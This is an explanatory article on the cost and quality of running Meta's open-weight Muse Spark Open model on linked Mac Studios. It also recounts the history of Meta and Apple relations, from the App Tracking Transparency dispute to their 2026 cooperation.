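The figures for the Macs include electricity but leave out the time the agent spends waiting for code to run. They are also based on a constant generation speed throughout the job, though longer contexts slow the model down. Even so, buying looks much less wasteful here than when comparing output alone. A developer with a heavy agentic workload should find out how a host bills repeated tokens before deciding.

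Running several requests at once would help the Macs most. If the routers picked experts at random, eight simultaneous requests would use about 57 of the 256 experts in each layer, compared with 8 for a single request, so the Macs would have to read much more data. But the requests would share the fixed delays that take up much of the time per token. If those delays stayed the same, generating one token for each of the eight requests would take roughly 50 milliseconds, compared with 27 for one token now. The four Macs would then write about 160 tokens per second in total, and the hardware would cost around $3 per million tokens if it ran eight tasks day and night for three years. That is below Doubleword's price, but Apple has not published a test of this kind.

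Hosts do the same thing on a larger scale. They combine requests from many customers, so their expensive chips are seldom idle.

### How good the model is

A buyer would get a capable model, but several free models were already ahead of it when it came out. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. 凤凰网's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026) ["America's strongest open-source model has just been released! Would it rank only seventh in China?"] listed the index scores the day after the release. The score for Mistral Large 4, a French model, comes from Lambert.

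| Open-weight model | Country | Index score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | China | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | United States | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 38 |

Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, also scored higher than Muse Spark Open. The gap widened on 23 October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the index in fourth place overall. Artificial Analysis (2026) expected the new model to lead the open-weight models.

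Muse Spark Open scored its 39 at a high reasoning setting called xhigh. Owners who choose a lower setting for faster answers will probably get somewhat worse results.

The best closed models are further ahead. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.2 a score of 57, against 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 63 for Claude Opus 5. These scores aren't comparable with the October ones. Lambert estimated that the extra safety training lowered Muse Spark Open's score by only one point, so most of the fall from 57 to 39 must come from a change in the index. The September scores still show roughly how far behind the model was, and the leading companies have since released stronger models.

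Meta's claim to have "the most capable US open-weight model to date" was sound in October. Lambert agreed, and noted that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

It is less certain now because Amazon released another American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Only a comparison on the same tests could show which is better.

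### Cheaper ways to get similar results

Of the rival models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash most weakens the case for buying a cluster. It matched Muse Spark Open's score in October, and Doubleword charges $0.12 per million input tokens and $0.48 per million output tokens for it, about a tenth of the price of Muse Spark Open. Tom's Hardware's tests showed that it also runs on a single 256GB Mac Studio, which costs $10,799 with the faster chip, a quarter of the price of the four-Mac cluster. The version that fits on one Mac may score lower than the one Artificial Analysis tested, but the same is true of the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open.

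Enthusiastic reviews of the M5 Ultra mostly describe this cheaper kind of setup. In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) called a single Mac with 256GB "a dream machine for local AI agents".

People who don't mind using a hosted model can get a better one without buying hardware. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.3 four points above version 1.2.

### Who has reason to buy

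A cluster of two Mac Studios most clearly suits an organisation that cannot send its material to another company, such as a law firm with confidential files or a laboratory whose computers have no internet connection. It cannot use a hosted model, however cheap. It should still try a smaller model on one Mac first, and buy a cluster only if the smaller model can't do the work.

Some of these buyers will also refuse to use Chinese models, which rules out DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Lambert has found that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality. For buyers who refuse Chinese models, Muse Spark Open has few serious competitors, although Ergo may now be one.

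A small team of programmers could also make good use of a cluster by sharing it during the day and leaving long jobs to run overnight. The team would need to measure how fast the Macs handle several requests at once, since whether the cluster is worth its price depends on that speed. The purchase is easier to justify for a video studio that already needs Macs with a lot of memory, because it would have spent most of the money anyway.

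Companies planning to build the model into a product should check the licence before ordering the hardware. According to Lambert, they need a separate agreement with Meta if revenue across their whole business exceeds $20 million a month, but internal use is permitted.

Single-machine alternatives to the two Mac Studios cost even more. TechRadar puts the price of Nvidia's GB300 DGX Station, a desktop computer with 748GB of memory, at almost $91,100. But someone who only wants help with code a few times a week would do better to follow Cross's advice and rent.

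## From the 2021 ad-tracking fight to working together

Meta and Apple had spent years as public opponents before they worked together to run Muse Spark Open on linked Mac Studios, a setup few people will ever use. Their biggest fight was over App Tracking Transparency, a 2021 Apple rule that makes apps ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta expected the rule to cost it $10 billion in one year. The rule is still in force, and the companies most likely cooperated because they found a project that suited both of them without settling that dispute.

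### Quarrels before the tracking rule

In 2012 Apple built Facebook into the iPhone's software. Owners could sign in once in the phone's settings and then post photos and links from other apps. Apple removed the feature in 2017, along with similar ones for Twitter, Flickr and Vimeo, so the change did not single out Facebook. 极客公园 repeats a report that the two companies last worked together publicly around 2017.

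Relations between Apple and Facebook soured publicly in March 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission, and an interviewer asked Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, what he would do in Mark Zuckerberg's place. "I wouldn't be in this situation," Cook replied. Fried recalls that Zuckerberg called Cook's comments "extremely glib". Apple earns most of its revenue from devices, and Cook criticised businesses that make money from their users' data. Zuckerberg answered that a service for people who can't afford to pay has to carry advertising.

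The next clash, in January 2019, was over Apple's enterprise certificates, which let large companies put their own apps on employees' iPhones without going through the App Store. Facebook had used its certificate to give members of the public, some of them teenagers, an app that collected data about how they used their phones, and it paid them to take part. Apple revoked the certificate, and the apps Facebook had signed with it stopped working, including the test versions its engineers relied on. Apple restored the certificate about a day later. Apple had good grounds, because Facebook had broken the terms, but Facebook's managers also learned how quickly Apple could disrupt their work.

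### How App Tracking Transparency works

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a string of letters and digits that is the same in every app on the phone. Before 2021, apps could read it without asking, unless the owner had turned it off in settings.

Suppose someone sees an ad for running shoes in the Facebook app and buys a pair two days later in the shop's app. The shop's developers have included Facebook software in their app that sends Facebook the phone's identifier and the price of the shoes. Facebook has already read the same identifier in its own app, so it can match the purchase to the person who saw the ad.

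The shop learns from that match that its ad led to a sale. Facebook learns that this person buys running gear. With thousands of such matches, it can look for other people who resemble the shop's customers and show them the ad too.

Apple began enforcing the permission prompt in April 2021 with version 14.5 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. To get the identifier, an app now has to ask the owner for permission to track their activity across other companies' apps and websites. Developers can add a sentence of explanation, but they can't change the two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the owner refuses, the app receives a string of zeros. Apple also forbids developers from getting around a refusal, for example by matching email addresses, but detecting that is much harder than withholding an identifier.

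Each app has to ask separately, which makes refusals more damaging than they first appear. Facebook can match the shoe purchase through the identifier only if the buyer has allowed tracking in both apps. If a quarter of people allowed it in each app, and the two decisions were unrelated, the share of buyers Facebook could match would be:

0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or about 6%

The real share would be higher, because someone who says yes to one app is more likely to say yes to another, but it could not exceed a quarter. Most people refused, according to 极客公园.

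When people refuse tracking, Facebook loses information about what they do outside Facebook and Instagram. It can still use what they do inside those apps, and they don't see fewer ads. Apple offers advertisers a partial substitute that reports totals after a delay. A company can learn that a campaign led to 40 installations of its app, but not who installed it.

Advertisers can cut spending on ads that still work if the results are poorly measured. If the shoe shop spends $1,000 on ads that bring in 20 sales, each sale costs $50. But if Facebook can connect only ten of those sales to the ads, each appears to cost $100, and the owner may spend the money elsewhere. In September 2021 Facebook told advertisers that it was undercounting their ads' results on websites by about 15% among iPhone users.

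### The $10 billion estimate

In February 2022 Meta, the new name of Facebook's parent company, told investors that Apple's changes would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion. This was a forecast, though 极客公园 describes it as a loss that Meta later admitted. The expected loss was a little over 8% of Meta's 2021 revenue of about $118 billion.

The figure can't be checked directly, because there is no way to know what Meta would have earned without the prompt. Meta's revenue fell slightly in 2022, to about $117 billion, but the company was also losing users' attention to TikTok, the strong dollar reduced the value of its foreign sales, and many advertisers were cutting their budgets. The loss was probably in the billions, but the $10 billion figure is Meta's own estimate from early in 2022, and its managers had an incentive to emphasize a cause outside the company.

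Meta recovered fairly quickly. Its revenue reached about $135 billion in 2023 and $165 billion in 2024, helped by AI systems that choose ads well with less data from outside its own apps. Meta may still earn less than it would without the prompt, but by 2026, when its engineers were working with Apple's, the prompt no longer threatened the business as it had seemed to in 2022. That probably made cooperation easier to accept.

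### Small businesses, privacy and Apple's own ads

In December 2020, Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements arguing that Apple's plan would hurt small businesses. The argument is reasonable, because a shop that sells left-handed guitars needs to find the few people who might buy one, while a large brand can afford to show an ad to millions of people who will never buy anything. Facebook also warned that without personalised ads, small businesses could lose more than 60% of their sales per dollar of advertising. That figure exaggerated the likely effect, because the prompt removed only some of the data behind personalised ads.

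Apple replied that it was not banning tracking, and Cook said Facebook could continue as before if it asked people first. If most people refuse when asked, the earlier practice depended largely on not asking them. Advertisers objected that the prompt used the unattractive word "track" and didn't mention that refusing could mean less relevant ads or less money for a free app. Someone may want both privacy and free apps, and a prompt with two options can't show how much of one they would give up for the other.

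A more awkward charge for Apple was that the rule favoured its own advertising. Apple defines tracking as linking data from one company's apps and websites with data from another's. It sells ads too, mainly in the App Store, but chooses them using data from its own services, so that doesn't count as tracking. Meta can use data from its own apps on the same terms. But Apple runs the store where iPhone owners get nearly all their apps, and can see downloads and purchases there that an outside advertiser would need permission to track.

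European competition authorities have largely sided with the critics on this point:

- France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. The authority accepted the aim of the rule but not its design. Apple's prompt did not satisfy European privacy law by itself, so developers had to show a second request of their own, and users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice.
- Italy fined Apple about €98 million in December 2025, also over the double request.
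- Germany's authority took the preliminary view in February 2025 that Apple held other developers to stricter rules than itself. German publishers pressed for a fine in March 2026. In August Apple agreed to new rules for the prompt throughout the European Union, according to 9to5Mac's *App Tracking Transparency*, a running collection of news on the subject.

These decisions support only part of Meta's complaint. The regulators objected to unequal treatment and clumsy design, and none of them ruled that apps should be free to track people without asking. The French authority also found that smaller publishers suffered most because they depend on data from other companies. That is close to Facebook's argument about small businesses, but it also implies that Meta is among the companies best able to cope, because it has so much data from its own apps.

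Fried cites a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg privately told employees Facebook needed to "inflict pain" on Apple over the dispute.

### The Llama talks and the competition for staff

Apple and Meta discussed working together on AI two years before Muse Spark Open. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that they were talking about adding Llama, Meta's earlier family of models, to Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. But Bloomberg soon reported that the companies had talked briefly in March and that Apple had turned the idea down, as summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Wasn't Interested in AI Partnership With Meta Due to Privacy Concerns* (2024).

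Llama was already an open-weight model, so Apple could in principle have run it on its own servers without sending Meta any prompts. Either the talks were about a service that Meta would run, or Apple was also reluctant to associate Meta's name with its own privacy promises. If reputation was part of the problem, the Mac Studio project avoided most of it, because iPhone buyers don't encounter Muse Spark Open through Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Developers have to find the model, download it and start it themselves.

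Zuckerberg kept criticising Apple. In May 2025 he said Apple had blocked Facebook's early plans to run apps inside its iPhone app, telling the company it couldn't have "a platform within a platform", according to AppleInsider. Apple says such restrictions are necessary for privacy and security. Heise's *Zuckerberg complains about Apple* reports that he also objected to the tracking prompt and the App Store's rules, and described an "unfortunate dynamic" between the companies.

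In July 2025, Meta also recruited Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's own AI models, and several of Pang's engineers were telling colleagues they planned to leave for Meta or elsewhere, according to Fortune (2025). Alan Dye, Apple's head of software design, joined Meta later that year. In an interview covered by MacRumors' *Apple's Former Software Design Chief Alan Dye on Why He Joined Meta* (2026), Dye recalled that Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, made their pitch over dinner.

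### Did Apple's new chief executive make the difference?

The most quoted remark about the companies' improved relations is a joke by Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, who told Fried, "We're excited for mommy and daddy to be playing nice again." The joke doesn't explain why the companies made up, and Zuckerberg and Ternus didn't explain it either when they congratulated each other on X.

Apple's change of leadership is an obvious possible explanation for the two companies working together. Cook had argued with Zuckerberg in public for years, and John Ternus, who replaced him on 1 September, had no such history. 极客公园 also lists people first in its explanation. At the start of December a Meta executive hinted that the change had helped, according to AppleInsider's *Meta exec touts newfound Apple love-in amid AI tech power shift* (2026).

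The dates don't fit this explanation very well. Wang said in mid-October, six weeks after Ternus became chief executive, that the companies had been working together for several months, so the work almost certainly began under Cook. Cook is now executive chairman and still handles Apple's relations with President Trump and the Chinese government, according to Tech Brew's *The Ternus era*.

Ternus could have encouraged the project before becoming chief executive. He ran hardware engineering, including the Mac, and Rijo notes that Apple had disclosed the succession by May. But he has not been lenient with other technology companies. Tech Brew cites a Bloomberg report that he was one of the executives who approved Apple's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI, whose models Apple uses in its products. He was also chief executive in October, when Apple promised tighter controls on access to Mac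 data after the complaint about Meta's Muse agent. The change of chief executive may have had its clearest effect on tone, since a friendly public reply to Zuckerberg would have been much stranger coming from Cook.

### Daniel Gross as go-between

Wang gave more direct credit to Daniel Gross, who he said had "played a really big role" in getting the companies to work well together. Gross sold a start-up to Apple early in his career, worked on machine learning there, and joined Meta's superintelligence group in 2025, according to 极客公园.

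Wang's account is believable, since someone who has worked at both companies knows whom to call and what each side will refuse to discuss. But it rests on the word of one colleague at Meta, and nobody at Apple has publicly described Gross's part. Even if Wang is right, an introduction explains how the conversation started better than it explains why Apple said yes. Meta had many former Apple employees before 2026, and Apple still turned down Llama.

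### What each company gained

Most commentators attribute the improved relations to commercial interest. According to Fried, Meta benefits when its models are widely available, while Apple can show what its most powerful computers can do. Parekh (2026), in *‘Doing What It Takes’ in AI*, called the partnership surprising but treated it as one of several cases of technology companies putting rivalries aside on their own terms. 极客公园 goes further, arguing that AI forced the two together because Apple lacks a strong model of its own and Meta lacks a way to reach people.

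Apple had clear reasons to work with Meta. It had already connected OpenAI's and Google's models to Siri and Apple Intelligence, but 极客公园 points out that those models run in the cloud and Apple only provides access to them. A very large model that runs locally gives people a reason to buy a Mac with as much memory as possible. Running locally also fits Apple's long-standing message about privacy. The timing suited Apple too, because the 512GB Mac Studio went on sale two weeks after the announcement.

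According to 极客公园, Wang said that Muse Spark Open is not Meta's strongest model and is meant to attract developers who will start small and expand later. Many programmers use Macs, and Meta reportedly bought several hundred of them in 2026 for AI experiments. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg said people like open models because they can control and customise them and nobody can take them away, but he conceded that hosting them takes work. Software that runs the model on a Mac with a few commands removes some of that work.

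Meta also needs Apple's customers for its other products. Hall (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse for iPad following weeks as the top iPhone app* that Meta's Muse agent had been the most popular free iPhone app in the United States for weeks when Meta brought it to the iPad. That gives Meta a reason to be on better terms with the owner of the App Store, although nobody at either company has made that connection.

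Working together on this project also took much less goodwill than the Llama deal would have. Meta was going to publish the weights for everyone, including Apple's competitors, and Apple already had MLX and the technology for linking Macs. Neither company had to change its rules on tracking, share its users' data or drop a complaint. Because the model runs locally, nobody had to worry about what Meta might do with people's prompts.

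Other companies were making similar deals without a new chief executive or a well-connected go-between. Fried mentions that Anthropic rents computing capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year while competing with Musk's AI company. These deals make the commercial explanation more convincing than the personal ones. Ternus and Gross probably affected how soon Meta and Apple cooperated and how cheerfully they announced it.

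### Bosworth's remarks in December

Bosworth gave Meta's most detailed account of the thaw on 3 December 2026. He said relations were improving by the day, according to Jiemian (2026), a Chinese news outlet. According to EconoTimes' *Meta CTO Says Apple’s AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation* (2026), he reasoned that Apple had little need for outside partners when it led the industry, but might be more open to them now that it had fallen behind in data, computing power, talent and models. Bosworth said Meta hoped to cooperate in several areas and would continue to compete.

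This supports the commercial explanation and, unlike most of the commentary, comes from a participant. But Bosworth was describing the motives of a company he doesn't work for. He also said that Apple's difficulties had led some of its employees to consider new jobs. He had helped to recruit Dye, so this sounds partly like an invitation to join Meta.

His account of the past is also too simple. Apple was already looking for AI partners in 2024. It chose OpenAI and turned Meta down, reportedly over privacy, so a lack of interest in partners can't be the whole reason the companies stayed apart.

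Independent reporting gives some support to his view that Apple feels pressure over AI. *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Ternus pressed Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, in a private meeting for a more ambitious plan, and that the head of Siri engineering was considering his future. Apple could respond by signing more partners or by spending more on its own models, and the second would make Meta less useful to it.

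### Reasons to expect less

The sceptics have a good case. None of the old disputes is over. Apple still makes apps ask before tracking, and it accepted changes in Europe because of a regulator, not a settlement with Meta. The argument about the Muse agent and private messages was barely two weeks old when the companies announced their work on the Mac. Many of Apple's customers also remain suspicious. 极客公园 observed that almost all the top reader comments under one MacRumors article about the collaboration expressed distrust of Meta.

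The companies are also becoming more direct competitors in hardware. Levytam (2026) reported in *Meta Eyes Phone-Like Hardware and Revisits Smartwatch Plans* that Meta is considering larger handheld devices and watches built around the Muse agent, though it has not committed to a launch in 2027. The report appeared on the same day as Bosworth's friendly remarks. Bosworth has said he expects AI glasses to replace phones eventually. Sherwood News noted that annual sales are about 230 million iPhones and 2 million smart glasses, and that the glasses still rely on phones for much of their computing.

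In July 2026, possibly while the Mac project was under way, Bosworth named Apple among Meta's competitors in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026). He argued that to win, a company with a good model also needs products, distribution and a good experience for consumers. Apple is strong in all three, so it makes sense for Meta to want access to Apple's customers and to resent depending on the company.

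Beyond the Mac Studio, Jiemian lists Meta apps for the iPad, Apple TV and CarPlay (Apple's system for car screens), and a version of the Muse assistant for the Apple Watch. These show that Meta is investing more in Apple's platforms. They are weaker evidence of a partnership, because any developer can build apps for Apple's devices without special treatment from Apple.

### What a wider partnership would require

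Fried suggests that using Meta's models in Apple Intelligence would be a more significant step for Apple. Neither company had announced such a deal by early December 2026, and Rijo found no agreement covering Siri or the iPhone.

Muse Spark Open would be an odd choice for the iPhone itself. Its weights take up 493GB even in 4-bit form, so Apple would have to run it on servers. Apple could use its own servers to keep prompts away from Meta, but it would still need a separate agreement with Meta because Apple's revenue is far above the licence's limit for using the model in products.

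Apple might be more interested in Muse Wonder, the stronger model that Meta has kept closed. According to Meta, its most capable version ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index in October, two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Meta runs that model on its own servers, so unless it let Apple host a copy, questions to Siri would pass through Meta. That would raise the same privacy objection that reportedly ended the Llama talks.
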